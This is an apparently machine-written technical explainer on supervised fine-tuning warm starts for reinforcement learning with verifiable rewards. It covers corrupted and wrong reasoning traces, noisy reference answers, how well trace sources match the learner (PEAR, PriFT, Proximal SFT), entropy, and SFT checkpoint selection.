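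In one of the problems, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 students with brown eyes, then multiplies by 3/2 to get a class of 18. The six errors change it like this:

| Error | What goes wrong | Corrupted steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The result of a step is wrong | 6 × 2 = 10.41722; 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
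| Hallucination | A random number appears | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Operator | Multiplication replaces division | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Operand | A number from elsewhere takes the place of the right one | 6 × 2 = 12; 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | An extra operation appears | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72; 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | An operation is missing | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

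The program did not change the wording around the calculations. For example, the trace with the hallucination error still calculates the number of students with brown eyes (now 16) and then the class size (now 24).

Misra and colleagues varied the type of error, its position (the first or last calculation) and the share of corrupted examples, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. They also varied whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 360 corrupted datasets, plus the original. After SFT on each one, they ran the same GRPO training for 40,000 steps on the original GSM8K problems, using a checker with the correct answers.

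The main measure is pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is correct, so it is usually higher than ordinary accuracy. A pass@2 of 60% corresponds to an ordinary accuracy between 37% and 60%.

After SFT alone, pass@2 fell from 43.61% with the original solutions to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO, the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of the 60.71% reached with the original solutions. Even with the worst of the 360 corrupted datasets, the score after GRPO was only 1.83 points lower.

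The checkpoint with the lowest score after SFT recovered during RL, even though it started at about 0.04%, 43.57 points below the checkpoint trained on the original solutions. At that rate, only about one in 600 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, but 40,000 steps at one group per step would still produce about 60 such groups. A much shorter run might not have been enough. The type of corruption may also have helped. Correct traces with wrong final answers lowered SFT scores the most, and a model trained on them has little to relearn except to copy its last result into the answer.

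### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues then reduced the examples to three-line "form-only" traces, which consist of a marker that opens the reasoning, a single addition, and a marker that closes it, followed by the answer. One correct trace gives 786 for 26 + 760, while an incorrect one gives 26 for 655 + 115. They trained on sets of 8 to 256 examples of each kind, then ran the usual GRPO on GSM8K after each.

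| Warm start | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| All the original GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 form-only examples, correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 form-only examples, wrong sums | 69.30% |
| Best form-only set with correct sums | 69.82% |

So eight false additions led to a better model than thousands of correct solutions to the kind of problem on the test. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the layout of a response (form), and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works (function). Some earlier work on SFT alone is consistent with this. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which disrupting the structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content, and another in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

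### Form, or just less training?

The form-only sets differ from the GSM8K solutions in size as well as content. With a batch size of four and four passes through the data, eight examples produce eight SFT updates, while the full dataset produces about 7,000. *SimpleRL-Zoo* had found that more SFT can make a model perform worse after reinforcement learning, so the tiny sets may have done better because they changed the model less.

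Misra and colleagues acknowledge both differences and suspect that they work together. But they never tried eight ordinary GSM8K solutions, which would separate the two effects. If those solutions also led to about 69%, the amount of SFT would explain the result. If they led to about 60%, the detailed reasoning in the examples would be the more likely cause.

In the table, eight correct sums led to 60.93%, 8.4 points less than eight wrong ones. It is hard to see why false arithmetic would teach better than true arithmetic, so this gap is probably luck, either in the choice of examples or in the run itself. The researchers report no repeated seeds, and the gap is about as large as the advantage of the wrong sums over the full dataset, so 69.30% is a poor estimate of what eight wrong sums would usually give. The broader pattern is more reliable, because 11 of the 12 form-only sets beat all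 361 GSM8K datasets.

The checker accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, which may have lowered the score of the model without SFT, because that model laid out its responses badly. Given 32 attempts per problem instead of two, it reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the warm-started models. It could evidently solve most of the problems and write the answer in the required place, but not reliably. SFT may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model to write the marker consistently. A more tolerant checker might have had some of the same effect, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

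Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between scores after SFT and scores after GRPO (−0.06 for pass@1 and zero for pass@32). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the GSM8K checkpoints had similar scores after GRPO, which left little variation for the SFT score to predict.

### Wrong steps and missing methods

SFT contributes more than form. In the finite-field experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the method used in the examples mattered enormously, and that models never discovered a method their examples had left out.

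The two results are consistent if success depends on whether the model has a workable method, whatever its source. OLMo-2-1B could already solve some word problems by working through them in steps; Misra and colleagues put its starting accuracy at 22%. If every problem had that success rate, 86% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. None of the six errors removes the method. A trace that multiplies where it should divide still breaks the problem into steps and carries each result forward, so GRPO only has to reward the rollouts in which the steps are right. The form-only examples show no method for word problems, so the model must have learned one in pretraining. In the finite-field task, by contrast, the examples were the only source of methods.

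This is an inference from two experiments with different models and tasks. One more experiment on the finite-field task could test it, using four SFT datasets of equal size. Two would contain forward-only solutions and two would contain mixed solutions, with one dataset of each type correct and the other containing one arithmetic slip per trace. If the inference is right, the models trained on mixed solutions should both finish near 95%, and those trained on forward-only solutions near 60%. A fifth model, trained on eight form-only examples, would test the stronger claim that form alone is enough. If that claim is right, this model should do as well as the ones trained on mixed solutions.

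Training on thousands of shuffled traces taught a model to ignore the problem, which left reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward. The false sums also had answers unrelated to their questions, but there were at most 256 of them, and each trace still repeated the numbers in its question. Eight updates are probably too few to undo the connection between questions and answers that the model learned in pretraining.

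### Easy problems and hard ones

Developers often have only SFT scores to go on when they decide whether to filter out incorrect solutions. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model of the same name from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, tested whether filtering helps more on some problems than on others. The team took mathematics problems from a public dataset that labels each solution as correct or incorrect, divided the problems into easy and hard, and fine-tuned models on either correct solutions alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

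| Test | Easy, correct only | Easy, mixed | Hard, correct only | Hard, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.00 | 40.22 | 45.63 | 47.29 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.25 | 30.63 | 33.13 | 33.54 |
| LiveCodeBench V5 | 20.79 | 20.07 | 25.81 | 26.88 |

Training on wrong solutions lowered all three scores when the problems were easy and raised all three when they were hard. Most of the differences are small. The exception is a drop of nearly five points on AIME 2024, but AIME has only 30 problems a year. The models were also scored after SFT, without any reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these scores which dataset makes the better warm start.

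Su and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions to hard problems help the model by giving it a contrast with correct ones, but ordinary SFT trains the model to imitate both. A simpler explanation is that a long solution to a hard problem can be mostly right and still not reach the correct answer.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trace that misreads a graph of how far a driver has travelled. The vertical axis is labelled 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles, with a label every two grid lines. The trace counts each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20, so it gets 320 miles in five hours, or 64 miles per hour, when the right answer is 32. The rest of the reasoning is sound, including several checks, except that the checks all repeat the same mistake.

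Other traces marked wrong aren't wrong at all. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics traces marked wrong, it scored 66.2% on general reasoning tests, compared with 51.4% after training on traces marked correct. On mathematics the two models tied. But when the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the 3,660 "wrong" traces, it blamed 2,599 of them (71%) on a bad reference answer or on a checker that had misread a correct one. The experiment therefore says little about learning from bad reasoning. (Their one test with reinforcement learning compares two ways of weighting the SFT loss, not correct traces with incorrect ones.)

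Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also report a benefit from wrong answers. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model on about 39,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, then tried adding about 98,000 incorrect ones. Adding the incorrect solutions improved results on general reasoning, and the resulting model matched one trained by reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues think the incorrect solutions help because many of their intermediate steps are right. The additions also made the dataset three and a half times larger, which may account for some of the gain, although the researchers ruled out extra computation as the explanation after a separate test.

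On Countdown, SFT scores can overstate how much filtering out incorrect solutions matters after reinforcement learning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on solutions from a larger one. Models trained on correct solutions reached 34% to 38% accuracy, compared with 16% to 21% for those trained on incorrect ones. But in separate Countdown runs by Cai and colleagues, whether the solutions were correct made little difference after reinforcement learning.

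### Wrong answers in the checker

Reinforcement learning can repair a bad warm start only if its rewards are correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with only incorrect reference answers. It scored 8.5% to 10% lower on competition mathematics than the same model trained with correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Using random numbers as reference answers did more harm, leaving the model worse than before training. The drop in score was 1.5% when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, and it grew with the share of errors.

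Earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning was surprisingly tolerant of wrong answers. Zhu and Kang looked at the data behind one of those claims and found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had failed to recognise other correct answers because of their format.

Real datasets can contain many errors. The researchers checked 600 examples from BIRD, a popular set of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate.

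A wrong answer matters far more in the checker than in the warm-start data. Wrong answers in the SFT data affect where the model starts, but correct rewards can later push the model away from them. If the checker's reference answer is wrong, it penalises correct rollouts every time the problem comes up during reinforcement learning.

### What to filter and what to leave

The reference answers for reinforcement learning should get most of the checking. For *Klear-Reasoner*, Su and colleagues kept incorrect traces in their SFT data because most of the problems were hard, but they kept a mathematics problem for reinforcement learning only if most of 16 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the reference answer. That rule also discards problems that are too hard for DeepSeek-R1, so someone should look at a sample of the rejects.

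A script can apply most of the filters that are worthwhile in the warm start. It can remove traces that are paired with the wrong problem, are cut off before the answer, or have an answer the checker can't read. It can also catch final answers that contradict the last step. GRPO repaired that fault in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, but only over a long run, whereas the check takes almost no compute.

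A developer can discard wrong solutions to easy problems because correct replacements are easy to sample. On hard problems, filtering by answer can change what the model learns. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the data-generating model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the developer samples one trace per problem and keeps only the correct ones, nine-tenths of the remaining examples will be easy. Any method that appears mainly in solutions to hard problems will nearly disappear, and a missing method is a greater risk than a wrong step. It is better to sample more solutions to the hard problems first. If none is correct, the developer can keep a wrong one that uses a sensible method and stays on the problem.

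The direct evidence for this tolerance comes only from small models on school mathematics and puzzles. If the base model can't do a task at all, the examples have to teach the steps as well as the layout, and no experiment here shows that wrong steps would be harmless. Developers should use correct solutions for such tasks, even if that means a smaller dataset.

Teams should be stricter about the correctness of example solutions if anyone will rely on the model's written reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* trained models on traces swapped between problems, and these models outperformed ones trained on correct traces but still wrote invalid reasoning. *Position* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the accuracy of such models but left the validity of their traces very low. A reward for the final answer does not directly reward valid steps.

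## Matching the examples to the model that will learn from them

A correct, well-organised trace can still suit one model better than another. Most warm-start traces come from a stronger model, which can finish steps that the model in training (the learner) can't. SFT makes the learner more likely to start those steps, and during reinforcement learning it has to finish them on its own.

### Prefixes the learner never writes

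During SFT, the learner predicts each token from a prefix, which consists of the problem and everything the data-generating model has written so far. During RLVR, the learner writes its own prefixes, which soon diverge from those in the data. A learner that chooses the same next step as the trace 95% of the time would follow a 20-step trace to the end in 36% of its rollouts and a 100-step trace in fewer than 1%.

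*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes SFT as very efficient when the prefixes in the data resemble those the learner would write, because every token then provides a useful signal. When they differ, SFT improves the learner's predictions after prefixes it rarely writes and gives it no practice at recovering from its own.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct harm. Suppose a trace makes a clever substitution and then factorises the result in one line. SFT makes the learner more likely to try the substitution. But if the learner can almost never do the factorisation, it will usually get stuck there, when a clumsier method might have worked. SFT also trains the factorisation, so with enough examples the learner may acquire the whole sequence. The amount of data does matter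 in the experiments below.

### Two sources for the same problems

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared traces from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both models solved the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned four base models on each model's traces. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

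| Learner | R1 traces | GPT-OSS traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The GPT-OSS traces led to better results than the R1 traces for all four models, even though they were harder to fit. The SFT loss settled at about 0.6 on the GPT-OSS traces and at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces, so choosing the source with the lower loss would have led to worse results.

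To find out why, Li and colleagues had a language model label every step. In the R1 traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% developed the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in the GPT-OSS traces. R1 followed a proposal immediately with a new one 53% of the time, and GPT-OSS did so 34% of the time. The loss on R1's traces was lower mainly because they contained more routine tokens. On words that steer the reasoning, such as "perhaps" in R1's traces and "thus" in GPT-OSS's, the losses were much closer, at 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for GPT-OSS.

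The learners picked up these habits. On AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on R1 traces, and it sometimes returned to ideas that had already failed. Much of R1's branching seems to have been unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained, the models that learned from GPT-OSS got clearly worse, while those that learned from R1 changed little and sometimes improved. Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the R1 traces with the fewest branching words raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, and training on the half with the most lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces cut the average to 54.5%, so length wasn't the problem.

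The comparison shows that learners inherit a source's trace style, and that the style affects accuracy even when the problems are identical and every answer is correct. But it ends with SFT, so it can't show which source makes the better warm start. Reinforcement learning might have removed the useless branches, as it removed excess tool calls in the ASTER experiments. Or the branching might have helped by giving GRPO more varied rollouts to compare.

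In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned five learners on traces from each of 11 models, and every learner did worse with GPT-OSS-120B's traces than with R1's. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both studies, scored 15.2% with GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 28.1% with R1's.

The most obvious difference is the amount of data, since Yang and colleagues used 5,000 problems, a hundredth of the number in the other study. A model may need many more examples to learn GPT-OSS's style before it benefits from the more direct reasoning. The benchmarks and training settings also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it is a reason not to choose a source for a large dataset based on a small SFT trial.

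### PEAR, step by step

PEAR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the same examples but changes how much each token counts. It borrows from off-policy evaluation, a set of techniques for estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The first step is to compare the learner's probability for each token with that of the data-generating model:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\beta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

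Here $\pi_\theta$ is the learner and $\pi_\beta$ is the data-generating model. A ratio below 1 means that the learner is less likely to write the token. PEAR then gives token *t*, in a trace of *T* tokens, the weight

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\Delta_j$$

The product covers only the tokens after *t*, so the weight measures how likely the learner is to produce the rest of the trace, compared with the model that wrote it. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. PEAR multiplies each token's ordinary SFT loss by its weight, treating the weight as a constant when calculating the gradient.

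The next table applies this to the substitution example, with each step shortened to a single token. The probabilities are invented, and $\gamma$ is 1 for simplicity.

| Token | Data-generating model | Learner | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitute | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| 2. Factorise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3. Solve | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

The learner is more likely than the data-generating model to make the substitution, so a rule based on that token's own ratio would raise its weight to 1.2. PEAR cuts the weight to 0.125 because the learner is unlikely to write the tokens that follow. The last token always has a weight of 1 because nothing comes after it.

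The sequence variant multiplies all the ratios together and gives every token in the trace the product as its weight, here 1.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.15. This makes whole traces count for more or less. The block variant gives neighbouring tokens a shared weight based on what follows the block. With blocks of two, the first two tokens in the example get 0.5 and the third gets 1.

A product of thousands of ratios can easily become enormous or shrink to almost zero, so PEAR also needs clipping. Zhang and colleagues limit the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, and the logarithm of the final weight to between −10 and 5. In the example, these limits raise the ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.92 each, and the first token's weight from 0.125 to 0.85.

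With the settings tested, PEAR responds mostly to long stretches that don't suit the learner, and one difficult step hardly matters. Without the discount of 0.999, it would take 125 tokens at the lower limit to bring a weight down to its floor, and a single token at the upper limit cancels almost four at the lower one. The discount also favours the end of a trace, because a token 1,000 places from the end keeps only 37% of its weight, and one 5,000 places away keeps less than 1%.

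### The best SFT score and the best starting point

Zhang and colleagues developed PEAR after testing whether better SFT objectives produce better starting points for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B generated about 100,000 correct solutions to SynLogic, a collection of program-generated logic puzzles. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 base models on these solutions with various objectives, then ran the same GRPO on each resulting model. The table shows pass@1 on SynLogic.

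| SFT objective | 1.7B, before RL | 1.7B, after RL | 4B, before RL | 4B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 22.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| TopLogP (only tokens the learner finds likely) | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| TopP (the same tokens, with loss 1 − *p*) | 13.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| BottomLogP (only tokens the learner finds unlikely) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| SFT with a light penalty for drift | 10.0 | 42.8 | – | – |
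| SFT with a heavy penalty for drift | 5.0 | 8.8 | – | – |
| PEAR | 20.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 63.8 |

The researchers single out TopLogP on the 1.7B model as the best objective before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. The detailed scores only partly support this. Plain SFT scored slightly higher than TopLogP before GRPO, and the model with the heavy penalty scored lower after it. On the 4B model, TopLogP finished second only to PEAR. The 1.7B model with the light penalty shows a clearer reversal, starting 12.5 points behind plain SFT and finishing almost 13 ahead.

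Most of the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles and a standard error of about five points for a score near 30%. The testing also seems inconsistent. The 1.7B model's pass@128 after plain SFT is 20.0%, lower than its pass@1, which can't happen under the same conditions. A second, unlabelled PEAR entry for that model falls from 32.5% to 22.5%. The scores are good enough to show that the ranking can change during reinforcement learning, but not to rank the objectives precisely.

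PEAR's headline gain on logic games comes from a different test, in which the researchers used SynLogic for SFT and another puzzle collection, Enigmata, for GRPO and the final evaluation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 38.3% with PEAR, 13.1% with plain SFT and 2.8% without any SFT. For the 4B and 8B models, PEAR led plain SFT by 10.3 and 8.4 points, respectively.

PEAR's largest gain on mathematics was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces. After GRPO, its pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 5% with plain SFT and 35% with PEAR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the size of this gain to an unusually large mismatch between the model and Qwen3-8B, which generated the new traces. But DeepSeek had reported scores of 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500 for the released model. After GRPO, it scored 1% and 36% with plain SFT, and 14% and 72% with PEAR. Different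 test settings may explain some of the drop, but both warm starts seem to have damaged a model that could already reason, PEAR less than plain SFT. PEAR raised the other three models' average accuracy across five benchmarks by four to six points, which is a better guide to what a developer might gain.

The evidence for looking at later tokens is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token by its own ratio, average mathematics accuracy after GRPO was lower than with plain SFT for three of four model sizes, while PEAR improved all four. But on SynLogic, the 1.7B model scored 45.0% with the token-level version of PEAR, compared with 57.5% with one weight per trace and 68.8% with blocks of eight tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving more weight to traces, or long passages, that suit the learner.

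PEAR needs probabilities from the model that generated the data, which the makers of closed models may not release. Another model's probabilities can substitute for them. For a 1.7B learner trained on data from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B's probabilities worked about as well as Qwen3-8B's own. But these two models belong to the same family, and a substitute for an unrelated closed model could be much less accurate.

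### Proximal SFT and PriFT

PEAR evaluates a token by what comes after it. Two other methods ignore the rest of the trace and limit how strongly SFT pulls the learner towards individual tokens.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit to SFT on how much a token's probability can rise in a short period. The method keeps a recent copy of the model, updated every few steps, and stops training on a token once its probability is more than 28% above the copy's. A token that starts at 1% would need roughly 16 updates of the copy to reach 50%. The limit mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the model adopted the style of long reasoning gradually.

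Entropy dropped markedly after each pass through the data with plain SFT, but with Proximal SFT it fell smoothly and stayed higher throughout the later reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Learner | Plain SFT | Plain SFT + RL | Proximal SFT | Proximal SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.0 | 52.4 | 47.0 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

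Proximal SFT started about a point behind plain SFT on both models and finished about a point ahead. Its lead after reinforcement learning was larger on tests outside mathematics, at 4.2 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama. About two-thirds of that lead came from IFEval, a test of following instructions, where plain SFT had badly lowered both models' scores.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by the probability that the learner gave it before SFT began, so a token that started at 60% gets a weight of 0.6 and one that started at 1% gets 0.01. DFT, an earlier method, uses the same rule but takes the probability from the learner as it trains. That creates a loop in which a likely token gets a large weight, training makes it more likely, and its weight grows again. A large share of tokens ended up with almost no entropy under DFT, while the learner stayed uncertain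 about more of them under PriFT.

A second version, PriFT-mass, avoids giving most of the weight to easy tokens. It adds up the starting probabilities of the example's token and every other token that is no more likely, then keeps the example's token if the total is at least 0.5. If the example's token is the second of three candidates with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, its total is 0.60 and it is kept. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, its total is 0.05 and it is dropped.

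The next table shows averages on mathematics, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| Learner | SFT method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Plain SFT | 17.8 | 32.2 | 61.6 |
| | DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 59.1 |
| | PriFT | 31.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| | PriFT-mass | 32.7 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Plain SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
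| | DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| | PriFT | 36.7 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| | PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

DFT and PriFT were almost level before reinforcement learning, but afterward PriFT led by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.6 on the larger. The two methods use the same examples and weighting rule, so this comparison is clean. The comparison with plain SFT is less one-sided, because on the larger model plain SFT matched PriFT on pass@16 and beat PriFT-mass. Wang and colleagues didn't include a run without SFT, so these results can't show whether any of the warm starts was better than none.

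The three methods reflect different views of what makes a good starting point. Proximal SFT and PriFT are designed to limit how far the learner moves from its existing behaviour. PEAR moved the learner further during SFT than plain SFT did, and reinforcement learning then had less to change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change matters more than its size. Their results with the drift penalty fit this, because a light penalty helped a great deal and a heavy one left the model with little to build on.

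In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PEAR beat Proximal SFT and DFT on competition mathematics and SynLogic. PEAR also takes its probabilities from the learner as it trains, but Wang and colleagues did not test it, so it's unclear whether it has a milder form of DFT's loop.

### Entropy when reinforcement learning starts

These papers often use entropy to explain why one checkpoint improves more than another. When entropy is low, the learner's rollouts for a problem are nearly identical, so few groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. *POPE* describes this as especially harmful on hard problems, where the learner is already unlikely to write a correct solution.

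Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured entropy in two coding models after different amounts of SFT on the same examples. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, entropy fell from 0.23 after one pass through the data to 0.12 after almost six, and the best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, entropy also roughly halved, from 0.40 to 0.19, but the best pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89%.

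The DeepSeek model solved 35% to 41% of problems at the first attempt before GRPO, so it could still produce plenty of mixed groups. The Qwen model solved only 15% to 19%, and after the longest SFT its success rate fell to 2% during GRPO, too low for most groups to be mixed. Low entropy therefore seems most dangerous when success is already rare. The size of the effect is less certain, since in a fuller evaluation after GRPO, with 128 attempts per problem, the Qwen checkpoints with the least and most SFT scored 59.7% and 55.3%. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy only at the start of the response, so their measurements provide little information about choices later in a trace.

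High entropy isn't enough either. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model began reinforcement learning with an entropy of about 2.0, and the fine-tuned version with about 0.3. The base model's entropy fell steeply within 20 steps and eventually dropped below the fine-tuned model's. Much of a base model's initial entropy may be uncertainty about layout and wording, which gives GRPO few useful comparisons. Entropy is most informative when comparing versions of one model on the same prompts, alongside a count of mixed groups.

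### When an unfamiliar source is worth it

The obvious objection to all this is that a model learns little from text it would have written anyway. Yang and colleagues found evidence for that. They measured how surprising each source's traces were to Qwen2.5-7B, using the average of −log *p* over the tokens. The least surprising traces, from Magistral-Small, scored 0.55 and led to 47.6% accuracy. Those from Qwen3-8B scored 0.65 and led to 52.0%, while those from GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.36 and led to 42.7%. The best traces were moderately surprising. (Short examples that are easy to learn can also be poor preparation.)

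Yang and colleagues suggest that a good trace contains tokens the learner wouldn't usually choose but still ranks highly. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio, which divides the average rank of a trace's tokens by their average surprise. A lower ratio is better. For a single token, the arithmetic works like this:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
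| Unexpected but plausible | 0.1 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Alien | 0.0001 | 500 | 9.2 | 54 |

Across the 11 sources and five learners, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after SFT. The strength of the source predicted accuracy much less well. All five learners were more accurate after training on traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking than on traces from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger and more accurate model. None of these runs included reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether a good ratio also predicts a good starting point for it.

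A stronger source is easiest to justify when the learner has no workable method of its own. The examples then have to supply the method, as in the finite-field experiment, and the learner can't acquire it while staying close to its existing behaviour. PriFT would be a poor choice here because it gives almost no weight to tokens to which the learner assigns very low probability. Wang and colleagues list tasks with little support in the starting model as an open problem. Plain SFT on many examples is safer for such tasks, and the two GPT-OSS results suggest that it may need far more than 5,000.

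Using several sources also seems to help, and here the evidence extends through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared puzzle solutions from one model with the same number from twelve. After SFT on these solutions and then GRPO on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.1% on MATH-500 with one source and 65.1% with twelve. With GRPO on puzzles instead, twelve sources raised pass@64 on held-out puzzles by about 18 points. Besides being more varied, a mixture is more likely to include solutions that the learner can carry out. It also reduces the risk of relying on a single source that suits the learner badly, which could explain part of the gain. Hou and colleagues similarly found that a carefully mixed SFT dataset clearly beat one written entirely by a larger model, though they compared SFT with reinforcement learning instead of running one after the other.

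Making the learner resemble the source of its examples is not a goal in itself. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on responses from Google's Gemini, then added an alignment stage before GRPO. The added stage raised the final score from 61.8 to 66.2, even though the model's responses were already close in meaning to Gemini's. Resemblance matters more if the next stage is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on the learner's own attempts. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) argues that SFT before distillation should bring the learner closer to that stronger model, whereas SFT before reinforcement learning should supply strong and varied behaviours to select from.

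A developer choosing between sources can have each one solve the same few hundred problems, then give the learner the first half of each correct trace and sample several endings. If the learner usually solves a problem from scratch but rarely finishes from the halfway point, the trace takes an approach the learner can't continue. If it fails from scratch but often succeeds from halfway, the trace probably contains useful steps that the learner can build on. This test follows from the mismatch argument, but none of these studies used it, so the developer should still fine-tune on the two most promising sources at close to the planned scale and run a short stretch of reinforcement learning from each.

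Reweighting the loss is worth trying when the dataset already exists and the learner can do some of the task. PriFT is the simplest method to add, since it needs only one extra pass of the starting model over the data. The weights don't need to come from a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller mathematics model using weights from a larger one, it did no better than with its own weights.

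## Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to send on

An SFT run produces a series of checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one for reinforcement learning. The natural choice is the checkpoint with the highest test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested that choice on an unusually large scale. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million hours of GPU time, and found that the checkpoint with the best SFT score often did not finish best. (The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.)

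### Higher SFT scores that don't last

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on long mathematical traces, then ran GRPO on each for three passes through a set of problems, which took up to five days. They repeated the GRPO stage at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

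Repeating the examples was one way to raise the SFT score without improving the final model. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four passes through the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. With eight passes, the SFT score was higher than with two, but the final score was visibly worse. In a test with Llama, the model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower on MATH-500 after SFT than the model trained on repeated examples, but almost 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

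Short examples had a similar effect. When the researchers trained Llama on only the shortest traces in a dataset, its SFT score rose faster than with randomly chosen traces, but its score after reinforcement learning was much lower. Kang and colleagues point out that short traces are closer to what the model already writes. This makes them easy to learn, but they prepare it less well for harder problems.

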